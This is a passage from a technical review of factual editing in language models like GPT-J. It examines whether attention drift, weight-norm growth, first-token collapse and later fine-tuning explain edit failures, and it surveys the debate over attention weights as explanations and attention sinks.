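Both measures describe a single head, and GPT-J has 16 heads in each of its 28 layers. Summing the changes over all heads gives the total shift, while taking the largest change in any head of a layer helps detect a concentrated one. If one head gains 0.40 and the other fifteen don't change, the sum and the maximum are both 0.40. If all sixteen gain 0.025, the sum is still 0.40, but the maximum is only 0.025. Signed changes can also cancel in the sum, as when one head gains 0.40 and another loses 0.40.

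### Comparing hidden states

Three simple measures compare a token's hidden state $h$ in the original model with its state $h'$ in the edited one: the length or norm $\|h'\|$, the distance $\|h' - h\|$, and the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos\theta = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}$$

Norm, distance and cosine similarity can give conflicting results about how much a vector has changed. If $h = (3, 4)$ and $h' = (6, 8)$, the norm doubles from 5 to 10 and the distance is 5, but the cosine is 1 because the direction is the same. If $h' = (-4, 3)$ instead, the norm is still 5, but the distance is about 7.1 and the cosine is 0.

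A change in a hidden state's direction is more likely to affect attention than a change in its length. Before a head computes queries, keys and values, the network rescales each hidden state to a standard size, so doubling only the state's length doesn't change the head's input. The angle between the original and edited states is still a crude guide, because it summarises a change across all 4,096 dimensions of GPT-J's hidden state, while a particular head's key depends on a much smaller set of directions. A small turn in one of those directions could change the attention weight more than a large turn elsewhere, which might have no effect.

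### The correlations with wrong answers

Wang and colleagues computed these measures for ROME edits to GPT-J and correlated them with the probability the edited model gives to the new object, which is the wrong answer in both tests. They used the Pearson coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely the relationship between two quantities follows a straight line.

| Measure | Distraction test | Relation test |
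|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, summed over heads | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Weight on the last subject token, largest change in any head | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Weights on the other tokens, largest change in any head | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Weight on the last subject token, summed over heads | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Norm of the edited hidden state | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Distance between hidden states | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Cosine between hidden states | 0.02 | −0.15 |

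The total in the first row covers the layers where attention outputs had the most effect on the answer, which were layers 16 to 22 for the distraction test and 14 to 23 for the relation test. On both tests, items with more drift tended to have more error. A straight-line relationship with drift accounts for 24 per cent of the variation in error on the distraction test and 38 per cent on the relation test (the squares of the Pearson coefficients). The rest has some other source or follows a curve that the Pearson coefficient doesn't capture.

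The drift is modest. In the published plots, the totals reach about 4 nats on the distraction test and 7 on the relation test. Averaged over the 112 and 160 heads in those layers, respectively, these maximums are about 0.04 nats per head, a tenth of the value in the worked example. A few heads could still change much more than the average.

Wang and colleagues conclude from the next three rows that the main trigger is excessive attention to the last subject token by certain heads. The subject's weight correlates more strongly with errors than the weights on other tokens do, and the largest change correlates more strongly than the sum. But some of the gaps are small, such as 0.53 against 0.50 on the relation test, and may be due to chance. The other tokens together lose whatever weight the subject gains, so the measures for the subject and for the other tokens partly measure the same change.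 On the relation test, total drift (0.62) predicts errors better than any measure limited to the subject. The evidence that a few heads trigger the errors by attending too much to the subject is therefore stronger for the distraction test than for the relation test, where ROME does the most damage.

### The sign of the difference

There is a problem with how the paper writes the subject measure. With $W$ for the weights before editing and $W^*$ for those after, the printed formula is

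$$\sum_l \max_h \left(W_{l,h}[s] - W^*_{l,h}[s]\right)$$

This measure subtracts attention after the edit from attention before it, so a positive value means that a head has lost attention to the subject. Taken literally, the correlation of 0.55 would mean that errors are associated with heads losing attention to the subject, the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

This is most likely a slip in the notation, because Wang and colleagues describe excessive attention throughout, and their remedy restrains heads whose weight on the subject has risen above the original model's maximum. The order of subtraction still matters to anyone repeating the analysis. For the summed measure, reversing it only flips the sign of the correlation, so unless they computed after minus before, their +0.43 and +0.50 count against over-attention. For the largest change, before minus after finds the head with the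 greatest loss and after minus before finds the one with the greatest gain, so the published figure for one can't be used to infer the other.

The KL results don't depend on the answer to this question, but they can't be used to answer it, because the divergence is positive whichever way attention shifts. Wang and colleagues have released their code, which should show what they computed. It would help if a replication reported gains and losses in attention separately.

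### What the correlations leave open

The edit itself could cause both drift and error. Some target vectors are more extreme than others, and a more extreme one could both attract attention and carry more of "New York" in the values that heads collect. Drift and error would then rise together even if the new content alone caused the error. A researcher could test this by comparing edits of equal strength. The size of the weight update, or the probability of the new object after a paraphrase, would be a better measure of strength than the probability of the new object on the edit prompt, which hardly varies because ROME raises it to 99.4 per cent on average.

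Some of the attention drift could also result from the error. Suppose the last token picks up "New York" in layer 15 through a head whose weights haven't changed. This changes the token's queries in later layers, so attention drifts there, but by then the model may already favor the wrong answer.

The outcome measure adds noise to the correlations because it is the edited model's probability for the wrong answer, not the increase over the original model's probability. On the distraction test, the edited model's probability includes the original model's tendency to repeat the new object from the prompt. Subtracting the original model's probability for each item would remove that part.

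The near-zero figures for hidden states show that the length and overall angle of the change in hidden state predict errors poorly, which is unsurprising if attention heads rescale their inputs and respond to only a few directions. Wang and colleagues take the figures as evidence that attention drift has a more direct impact on the failure than the direction or norm of the edit vector. But in a ROME edit, nearly all attention drift comes from the changed state of the last subject token. The attention measure also has an advantage because it comes from layers 14 to 23, much closer to the output than the edit in layer 5. It's hard to know how large this advantage is because the paper doesn't report the layer or token at which it measured the hidden states.

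*The Anatomy of an Edit* compares successful edits with failed ones using attribution, which estimates how much each part of the network adds to an answer's score. Across several editors, attention in the middle and late layers mostly promotes the new answer when an edit succeeds. A head can do this with unchanged weights by reading a new value from the subject, so this finding fits both explanations.

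### Growing weights under repeated edits

Attention is one of several things that editing changes, and after many edits it may not be the most important. In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 edits in a row to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with ROME, MEMIT, PMET and MEND. With every editor, the Frobenius norm of the edited matrices (the square root of the sum of their squared entries) kept rising while the rest of the network stayed the same. Further training and fine-tuning of Llama-2 7B on programming data also enlarged its matrices, but they all grew together, which Gupta and colleagues believe is why the growth did no harm.

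In principle an edit could shrink a matrix. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, work out when it grows instead. For a ROME update simplified by replacing the matrix $C$ with the identity, the squared norm after edit $n$ is

$$\|W_n\|^2 = \|W_{n-1}\|^2 + \frac{\|v_*\|^2 - \|W_{n-1}k_*\|^2}{\|k_*\|^2}$$

The matrix therefore grows whenever the target vector $v_*$ is longer than the old response $W_{n-1}k_*$ that it replaces. Both measured lengths increased as the matrix grew, but the target's increased faster. Each edit then multiplies the expected squared norm by a factor slightly above 1 and adds a constant, so the norm grows exponentially. As expected, the logarithm of the norm rose in nearly a straight line over repeated MEMIT edits to Llama-3 and GPT-J.

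They then broke the loop by rescaling every target vector to a fixed length, measured on the original model. After a long series of single edits from CounterFact, GPT-J edited with MEMIT preferred the new object to the old one in only 49.5 per cent of cases, which is about chance. With the rescaling, it did so in 98.7 per cent. This is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, because they changed the norm themselves and the outcome changed. But the neighbour score was only 60.8 per cent, compared with 83.7 for the unedited model. Shrinking each update after computing it may not be enough. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* proves that the upper bounds on weight growth increase at the same rate with or without such corrections.

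The residual stream is a sum, so a layer whose edited matrix has grown too large can contribute too much of it. In a follow-up, *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 edits to layers 4 to 8 of Llama-3 8B. MEMIT increased the norm of the edited matrices more than tenfold. AlphaEdit, a variant that restricts updates to directions existing knowledge hardly uses, doubled it. They then measured the norm of every sublayer's output on 30,000 Wikipedia examples. Layer 8's MLP contributed about 1 per cent of the total before editing, 7 per cent after AlphaEdit and almost 40 per cent after MEMIT. The edited layers together contributed 85 per cent after MEMIT.

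Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking", meaning that the edits succeed partly because the edited layers' contributions outweigh those of the other layers. To test this, they changed MEMIT's objective to penalise $\|\hat{W} - W_0\|^2$, the squared distance from the original weights. The penalty raised the edit score on Llama-3 after 10,000 edits from 49.7 to 85.7 per cent, and the model kept its general abilities for longer. The neighbour score improved much less, from 51.3 to 58.5 per cent.

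In the earlier experiments on GPT-2 XL, after 2,000 ROME edits, the residual stream had its usual length up to the edited layer, 17, but only about half of it at layer 40. Gupta, Fang and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the original model to distinguish the hidden states of one layer from those of another, which they did almost perfectly. On the edited model, the same classifiers often assigned hidden states to the wrong layer, starting just after the edited one. The attention heads above the edit were therefore receiving inputs unlike those in training, and their attention would probably shift on many kinds of prompts, including those that didn't mention an edited subject.

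That is a different problem from the one Wang and colleagues studied, because accumulated growth can't explain failures after a single edit. A model with thousands of edits may have both kinds of damage, and a measure of attention drift would combine them. Comparing the model just before and just after its latest edit would isolate the drift caused by that edit.

### When the subject is the first token

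A single ROME edit could also make a model collapse. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) calls such cases "disabling edits", because the model collapses immediately wherever the edit comes in a series. In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that almost all the cases in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had a one-word subject, encoded as one token, at the start of the prompt.

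The cause was an inconsistency in ROME's code. The update divides by $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*$, in which the lookup key appears twice. The code used the averaged key in one place and the key of the bare subject, with no text before it, in the other. Usually the two keys are similar and the inconsistency is harmless. The exception is when the bare subject's key comes from the first token of the prompt, which can attend only to itself and, in these models, has a very different internal state from later tokens. The product of the two keys was then close to zero. In GPT-J the denominator averaged 0.04 instead of 12.78, which made the update enormous.

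Yang and colleagues measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among. GPT-J's perplexity on ordinary text was 49 before editing. The worst collapsing edit raised it to 25,909, while the highest value among 1,000 ordinary edits was 51. Using the averaged key in both places brought the worst case down to 52. However, only 31 per cent of the edits in these cases then succeeded, because the test prompts still began with the subject and so produced the odd first-token key. When a random text was also put in front of the test prompt, all of them succeeded, though only 33 per cent carried over to paraphrases.

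Llama and Mistral models largely avoid this collapse because their tokenizers put a special start token before the text, so the subject is never the first token. When Yang and colleagues removed the start token, these models collapsed too.

This history matters when measuring drift because one collapsed model can dominate an average. In Wang and colleagues' results, ROME raises GPT-J's mean perplexity from 44 to 68. One or two collapses as bad as Yang and colleagues' worst, out of 1,683 edits, would be enough to cause that increase. Llama-3's perplexity also rises, from 43 to 53, so first-token collapse is unlikely to be the only cause. A sensible precaution is to check perplexity after every edit and report extreme cases separately before computing a correlation.

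### What later fine-tuning does to an edit

Developers often fine-tune a model after editing it, which changes its internal states again. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned edited models on common-sense questions unrelated to the edits. They used full fine-tuning as well as LoRA and DoRA, two methods that need less compute because they train only a small number of added weights. The drop in edit success varied widely. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J on ZsRE questions, LoRA reduced edit success from 99.1 to 84.5 per cent, while full fine-tuning reduced it only to 98.7. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama-2, LoRA reduced it from 93.2 to 50.5 per cent. The paper also reports the share of edits that flipped from success to failure, but some of those shares are too small to account for the drop in success, so the success rates are safer to rely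 on.

To see why edits fade, Cheng and colleagues measured how far editing, fine-tuning, or both in turn moved the hidden states away from the original model's. They used 80 prompts, half about edited facts and half from the fine-tuning tasks. Editing moved the states mainly from the edited layers onwards. Fine-tuning moved them at every layer and much further, in a direction nearly at right angles to the edit's. After both, the states were much like those after fine-tuning alone. In a smaller comparison, with 20 prompts of each kind, the edits that survived fine-tuning had initially caused larger shifts than those it erased.

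If fine-tuning shifts a state at right angles to an edit, it does not cancel the edit. For example, if the edit moves the state by $(1, 0)$ and fine-tuning moves it by $(0, 5)$, the total shift is $(1, 5)$, which still includes the edit's full contribution. But that contribution is now a small part of a longer vector, and after rescaling it may be too weak to determine the answer. The edit would then be drowned out rather than strictly erased, much as oversized matrices drown out the rest of the network.

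The evidence that fine-tuning overwhelms an edit is weakest on prompts about the edited facts, where it matters most. Cheng and colleagues plotted GPT-J's states separately for these prompts and for prompts from the fine-tuning tasks. The states of the fine-tuned models were clearly separate from those of the other models on the fine-tuning tasks, but mixed with them on the edited facts. Much of the large average shift may therefore come from prompts that have little to do with the edits.

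In another experiment, they made 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama-2, all of which succeeded, and then fine-tuned the model. The success rate fell to 90.6 per cent when they trained all the layers, 57.8 per cent when they trained only the edited layers, and 60.3 per cent when they trained only the other layers. Training fewer layers probably changes each one more, which could explain why partial training did more damage. But when they trained only the other layers, about four in ten edits failed even though the weights in the edited layers had not changed. An edit therefore depends on how the rest of the network, including the attention heads, uses the altered state.

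## What attention weights can and cannot explain

An attention head's output depends on value vectors as well as attention weights, so the weights can drift after an edit without changing what the head adds to an answer. Researchers debated whether attention weights explain a network's output years before anyone measured the weights in edited models, and several of their results affect how to interpret the correlations between drift and error.

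### Weight and contribution

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) treat token $j$'s share of a head's output at token $t$ as the product $A_{t,j}\,f_j$, where $A_{t,j}$ is the attention weight and $f_j = W_O v_j$ is the token's value vector mapped to the size of the model's hidden state. The model scores a word such as "Paris" by taking the dot product of the last token's final state and a vector $u$ for that word. When $t$ is the last token, token $j$'s contribution to the score is therefore about $A_{t,j}\,(u \cdot f_j)$. This estimate ignores the final normalisation and whatever later layers do with the head's output.

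Suppose a head gives most of its attention to "The" and a little to "Tower":

| Token | Weight | $u \cdot f_j$ for "Paris" | Contribution to "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Tower | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.60 |

"Tower" has a quarter of the weight of "The" and adds more than seven times as much to the score.

One example is the distraction prompt, which states that the Eiffel Tower is in New York and then asks where the Louvre is. One head gives "Tower" an attention weight of 0.3 before and after the edit, but the edit changes the value vector. The rest of the network favours Paris by 0.5 in both the original and edited models.

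| | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on "Tower" | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| $u \cdot f_j$ for "Paris" | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| $u \cdot f_j$ for "New York" | 0 | 5.0 |
| Added to "Paris" | 1.2 | 0.15 |
| Added to "New York" | 0 | 1.5 |
| Final lead of "Paris" | 1.7 | −0.85 |

The edited model now finds New York more than twice as probable as Paris, and every measure of drift for this head is zero.

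### The debate over attention as explanation

By 2019, researchers often presented attention weights as explanations, typically as heat maps over the input words. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice on classifiers built from a recurrent network, which reads text word by word in both directions and produces a state for each word. A single attention layer averages these states, and a final layer makes the prediction. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

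In their first test, Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients, which measure how sharply the prediction responds to a small change in each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes. When they removed words one at a time instead, the averages ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. Agreement with gradients was much better in a simpler network that processes each word separately, with averages from 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network causes the weaker agreement, because its state for one word may hold information from the whole text by the time the attention layer reads it.

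For the second test, they kept the trained network fixed and changed only its attention weights. Randomly shuffling these weights often changed the prediction very little. They then searched for the attention weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value for classification, or 0.05 for question answering. For many inputs, they found weights close to the greatest possible distance from the originals. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the alternative ones emphasized "was", but the prediction was the same. Detecting diabetes from hospital notes was an exception, apparently because a few words determine the prediction when the patient has the disease.

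In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the importance of the states the attention layer reads, regardless of how those states relate to the original words. They erased a state by setting its weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to 1, and reran the final layer. Erasing the state with the highest weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one. But in their main type of classifier, 84 to 90 per cent of decisions, depending on the dataset, did not change under either erasure.

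Serrano and Smith erased attended items one after another until the model's decision changed. If attention weights ranked importance well, erasing items in order of weight should have changed the decision quickly. But in every model whose states mixed information from several words, the number of texts on which erasing by gradient took fewer erasures was at least 1.6 times the number on which erasing by weight did. In models without that mixing, the weights generally did as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention weights are a noisy predictor of importance.

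In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's finding that attention weights agree only weakly with gradients, but rejected the argument that attention is not an explanation because other weights can give the same prediction. They objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and searched for new ones separately for each text. A two-way classifier may reduce 179 words to a single number, so it is unsurprising that other weightings give the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that one explanation can be valid even if others exist.

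"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests of whether attention weights can explain a model's predictions. One gave every word the same weight. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes data but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a set of news articles. The news classifier hardly depends on its learned weights, so shuffling them can't show much about whether attention explains predictions. Another test retrained the network from eight random starting points to measure how much the weights normally vary. They varied little on a set of short film reviews but a great deal on the notes of patients without diabetes, so finding alternative weights for those notes is weaker evidence against attention as an explanation.

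A third test took the weights from the trained recurrent network and imposed them on a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. If the weights contained useful information about which words matter, the simpler network should benefit. For the fourth, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network, an adversary, to copy the original's predictions while keeping its weights far from the original's. It had to do this with one set of parameters for all texts. The adversary succeeded, with F1 scores about equal to the original's. But its weights were mostly poor guides for the simpler network:

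| Weights imposed on the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. The table is good evidence that trained weights carry information about which words matter. But Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that the adversary's success should worry anyone who wants the one true account of how a model reached its prediction. This concern applies to causal claims about drift, because they are accounts of that kind.

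### From classifiers to language models

None of these experiments used a language model, and their numbers don't transfer to one. The classifiers had one or two attention layers, and the experiments altered only the last one, just before the output. GPT-J has 448 heads, a residual stream that carries information past all of them, and later layers that process what each head adds. If a researcher changes the weights in layer 14, the queries and keys in layer 15 change too. Serrano and Smith warned that in language modelling, where the output is one word from a whole vocabulary, almost any erasure might change the top answer. They hadn't tested multi-head attention or the scaled dot-product form that transformers use.

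How well attention weights explain a model's output may depend on the form of attention. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, estimated how much information each state carried about a classifier's output, and checked whether the most informative states got the highest weights. Additive attention, an older form, did better than scaled dot-product attention. This result may not carry over to transformers, because for the classification tasks they had removed the query, so the dot-product version scored every state against one fixed vector, whereas GPT-J's heads compute a new query for each token. Jain and Wallace found the two forms generally comparable.

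The problem of mixed states carries over to language models, where it is probably worse. An attention weight on "Tower" applies to everything that earlier layers have put into the state at that token. On the standard account of recall, this includes many of the tower's attributes, and we can't tell from the weight which of them the head used.

Drift studies also compare the same token in two models, whereas a heat map compares different words within one prompt, and those words may have very different value vectors. This is an advantage for most tokens, because an edit to another entity barely changes their values. The exception is the last subject token, which matters most in the over-attention explanation and whose value the edit is designed to change.

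Recent work on large models tends to test explanations by intervening. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), for example, tests attributions for Llama 3 and Qwen 3 by perturbing the input and recording how the output changes, much as Serrano and Smith did inside their classifiers. On two question sets, graph-based attributions beat the simpler versions in all 40 comparisons. These tests compare attribution methods with one another and don't evaluate raw attention weights.

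### When different weights give the same output

Jain and Wallace found alternative weights by searching. Brunner, Liu and colleagues proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) that such weights must exist when the text is long enough. For example, if three tokens have the single-number values 1, 0 and −1, the weights (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.87, 0.11, 0.02) both give an output of 0.85, so nobody could tell from the output which set the head had used.

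Real value vectors are longer, so it takes more tokens to produce the same ambiguity. Stack the vectors $f_j$ into a matrix $T$ with one row per token, so that a row of weights $a$ gives the output $aT$. If there are more tokens than the value vector has dimensions, the rows can't all be linearly independent, and some non-zero $x$ satisfies $xT = 0$. Adding $x$ to the weights then leaves the output unchanged:

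$$(a + x)\,T = aT$$

The new weights must also sum to 1, so the entries of $x$ must sum to zero. This removes one dimension from the space of possible $x$, so the proof needs at least two more tokens than dimensions. The new weights must not be negative either. Softmax weights are always positive, so adding any sufficiently small multiple of $x$ keeps them positive, and there are infinitely many such multiples.

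Brunner and colleagues also removed the part of the attention weights that can't affect the output, and called the remainder effective attention. They tested this on BERT, a 2018 transformer whose attention heads have 64 dimensions. Effective and raw attention were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and diverged increasingly for longer ones, up to 128 tokens. In BERT's middle layers, the raw weights peaked at the separator token, which marks the end of a passage. This peak disappeared from effective attention, so it had not affected the output.

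This problem should rarely affect drift measurements. Each head in GPT-J has 256 dimensions (4,096 divided among 16 heads), and most edit tests are only a sentence or two long, so a head's full output will generally determine its attention weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) confirms the limit set by the size of the value vector and adds that the size of the key vector also matters. But the score of "Paris" is a single number, like the output in the three-token example, and many sets of weights could produce it even in a short prompt.

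Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, use the same mathematics to defend attention as an explanation. They object that effective attention weights may be negative and need not sum to 1, which makes them hard to read as shares. Their alternative, efficient attention, removes only the components whose entries sum to zero. The resulting weights still sum to 1 and are the same for any two sets of attention weights that give the same output. Naim and Asher argue that this uniqueness can support the kind of counterfactual a faithful explanation needs, namely that a different pattern would have meant a different output.

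Naim and Asher also claim to prove that efficient attention has no negative weights, but it can have them. In the three-token example, the removable components are the multiples of (1, −2, 1). Removing them from (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) leaves (0.76, 0.33, −0.09), which gives the correct output of 0.85 and sums to 1 but has a negative entry. Their uniqueness result still holds. In experiments with Wiegreffe and Pinter's classifier design, they confirmed that replacing the weights with their efficient version barely changed the predictions. They also report that the original and adversarial weights had nearly the same efficient version when the predictions were close. But the theorem guarantees this only when the attention outputs are equal, and a classifier can make the same prediction from different outputs.

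The defence makes little difference for drift in short prompts, because efficient attention is the same as raw attention when the weights are already unique. It still leaves out what the values contain.

### Scaling weights by their values

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector, $\|A_{t,j} f_j\|$, instead of the weight alone. They applied this to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The separator token received a very large share of the weight but added little, because heads that gave it high weights tended to have short value vectors for it (rank correlation −0.69). This fits an earlier finding by Clark and others that changing the weights on the separator hardly affected BERT's predictions.

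BERT also limited the influence of common words through their value vectors, which a map of its attention weights would not have shown. More frequent words tended to have shorter value vectors. The rank correlation between frequency rank and vector length was 0.75, compared with only 0.06 between frequency rank and attention weight. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) compares raw and scaled attention weights as signals for finding invented passages in generated text.

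In an edited model, scaling by length would detect some changes that plain drift misses, because the edit changes the subject's value vector. It would still miss a change in direction alone. If the edit replaces a vector that favours Paris with an equally long one that favours New York, the scaled weight stays the same. To detect this change, a researcher has to multiply $f_j$ by the difference between the vectors for the two answers, as in the worked examples.

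Even a correctly measured attention weight is not a share of the credit. If a head gives the subject a weight of 0.4, the subject does not necessarily account for 40 per cent of what the head did. The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit in game theory, adds the participants in every possible order and gives each one the average amount by which adding it raises the total. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, proved that attention weights can't be Shapley values unless every token receives the same attention. Shapley values always sum to the total being divided, so if the weights were Shapley values, the total would be the sum of all the weights. The weights from each token that attends to others sum to 1, so adding such a token always raises the total by exactly 1. All such tokens would then have equal Shapley values, which is a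 contradiction if they receive unequal attention.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also proved that attention flow, a processed version of the attention weights, consists of Shapley values. Attention flow treats the network as a system of pipes whose capacities are the attention weights, and calculates the maximum flow through each token. The result holds only for tokens within one layer, and the total that the Shapley values divide among those tokens is the flow itself. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that this total doesn't measure whether a prediction is correct. In an edited model, it wouldn't distinguish a flow that carries information about Paris from one that carries information about New York.

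If two components carry the same critical information and either would be enough, removing one at a time has no effect, so both appear unimportant. Several heads in an edited model could all be supplying "New York", and tests on single heads would then understate their role.

### Attention sinks

Many heads in large language models give most of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured the share of heads in Llama 3.1 whose average weight on the first token exceeded 0.8. It was 46 per cent in the 8B model, 73 per cent in the 70B model and 78 per cent in the 405B model.

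A large weight on the first token usually adds little to the output. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found value vectors at the sink that were typically at least three times shorter than others in the same head. The weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing to contribute has to put its attention somewhere, and a token with a tiny value vector is a safe place. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) gives the reason in one line:

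$$\Big\|\sum_j A_{t,j}\, v_j\Big\| \;\le\; \sum_j A_{t,j}\, \|v_j\|$$

If nearly all the attention weight falls on short value vectors, the output must be short. The key vector at the sink is also short, yet the sink receives high weight. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) attributes this to the angle between query and key, which is small enough to make up for the short key.

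Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. Of the tokens they plotted, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token has the shortest. They think attention sinks such as the start token are useful because they keep information from mixing too much as it passes through many layers. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt, the states of the other tokens changed much more if the start token had been removed. A factual edit also disturbs one token, so by the same reasoning, an edit that shifts attention from the sink to the subject would help the disturbance spread.

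Attention sinks can distort a measure of attention drift. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.80 on the first token, 0.10 on "Tower" and 0.10 on a full stop, and only "Tower" has a value vector that is not close to zero. If the weights change to 0.40, 0.10 and 0.50, the KL divergence is 0.39 nats, but the output hardly changes. If they change to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the divergence is only 0.12 nats, but the contribution from "Tower" triples. The signed change in the subject's weight, 0 in the first case and +0.20 in the second, reflects the change in output much better.

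The first token and the edited subject can also be the same token. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, removed the start token from the input of five models, and in four of them most heads still used the first token as a sink. They think part of the reason is that the first token can attend only to itself. When they forced the sixteenth token to attend only to itself, it became a sink too, strongly in four models and weakly in the fifth. GPT-J wasn't among the five, but its first token is known to have an unusual internal state, which caused the collapses under ROME. If a distraction prompt opens with a one-token subject, the weight on "the subject" may therefore include attention that the token receives only because it comes first. It would be sensible to analyse those prompts separately or put neutral text in front of them.

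Kiya and colleagues also warn about short texts. They counted a head as having a sink if its average weight on the first token was above 0.3. Attention from the last token averages 0.125 per token in an eight-token text and 0.016 in a 64-token text, so a head passes any fixed threshold more easily in a short text. The percentages for Llama 3.1 therefore don't show how common sinks are in a ten-word edit test.

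An edit might turn its subject into an attention sink. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) produced sinks at arbitrary positions by amplifying the variance of a token's representation. If an editor writes an unusually large target vector at the last subject token, that token could attract attention in a similar way, whatever the question. Such a sink would be harmful because its value vector carries the new object. This is speculation, since nobody has shown that edits reach the necessary size.

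Some sinks may carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026) mentions recent work finding that, in models that process images and text, the sink holds structured, global information and affects what the model generates. Some newer models, including Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss, have designs meant to reduce sinks, so their normal attention may look quite different from GPT-J's.

### Reading a drift figure in an edited model

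A drift figure describes where a head's attention goes, for example that a given head gives the subject 0.10 more weight on a given prompt after the edit. Wang and colleagues found correlations between drift and error, but these can't establish that drift is the cause without evidence about the values. A drift of zero doesn't rule out a head as a cause of error either, as the example with an unchanged weight of 0.3 showed.

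Suppose that in that example the weight on "Tower" had also risen, from 0.3 to 0.4. The value vector favoured Paris by 4.0 before the edit and New York by 4.5 after it, a change of 8.5. The head's effect on New York's lead over Paris then goes from −1.2 to +1.8, and the change of 3.0 splits into three parts:

| Source of the change | Calculation | Effect on New York's lead |
|---|---|---|
| More attention, old content | 0.1 × (−4.0) | −0.40 |
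| Old attention, new content | 0.3 × 8.5 | +2.55 |
| More attention to new content | 0.1 × 8.5 | +0.85 |

The first part is negative because, with the old content, more attention to the Eiffel Tower would have helped the model place the Louvre in Paris. This may be common in the distraction test, since CounterFact's neighbours share the edited subject's old object. Where this happens, extra attention to the subject does harm only because the content has also changed. In this example, the error would occur even without the drift. With the weight back at 0.3, the head still favours New York by 1.35, which outweighs the 0.5 by which the rest of the network favours Paris.

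Real heads may behave differently. Finding out requires reporting three things for each head in both models: the signed weight on the subject, the contribution of the subject's value to each candidate answer, and the weight on the first token. Wang and colleagues measured the contributions of attention layers in edited models and also tried replacing the attention weights. Replacement is the more direct test of whether drift causes the error, because it removes the drift but leaves the new content in place.

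## Swapping activations between the original and the edited model

To test more directly whether attention drift causes wrong answers or is only correlated with them, researchers remove the drift and see whether the wrong answers go away. They do this with activation patching, replacing an internal value in one run of a model with the value from another run and recording how the output changes.

Activation patching usually involves one model and two prompts. In an example from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), the researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the output of one component. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces that component's output with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component helps it recall where landmarks are. Causal tracing, which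 Meng and colleagues used to decide where to edit, is a variant in which the second prompt is the first with noise added to the subject's name.

In this experiment, the original and the edited model run the same prompt. Because the tokens are identical, every internal value in one run has an exact counterpart in the other. After a ROME edit, all the weights above the edited layer are identical too. Restoring the states of all tokens just above that layer would therefore make the edited model answer exactly as the original does, so a useful experiment has to replace much less.

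### Causing the error and curing it

Copying activations from the edited model into the original tests whether they are enough to cause the error, and the reverse swap tests whether the error depends on the edited model's activations.

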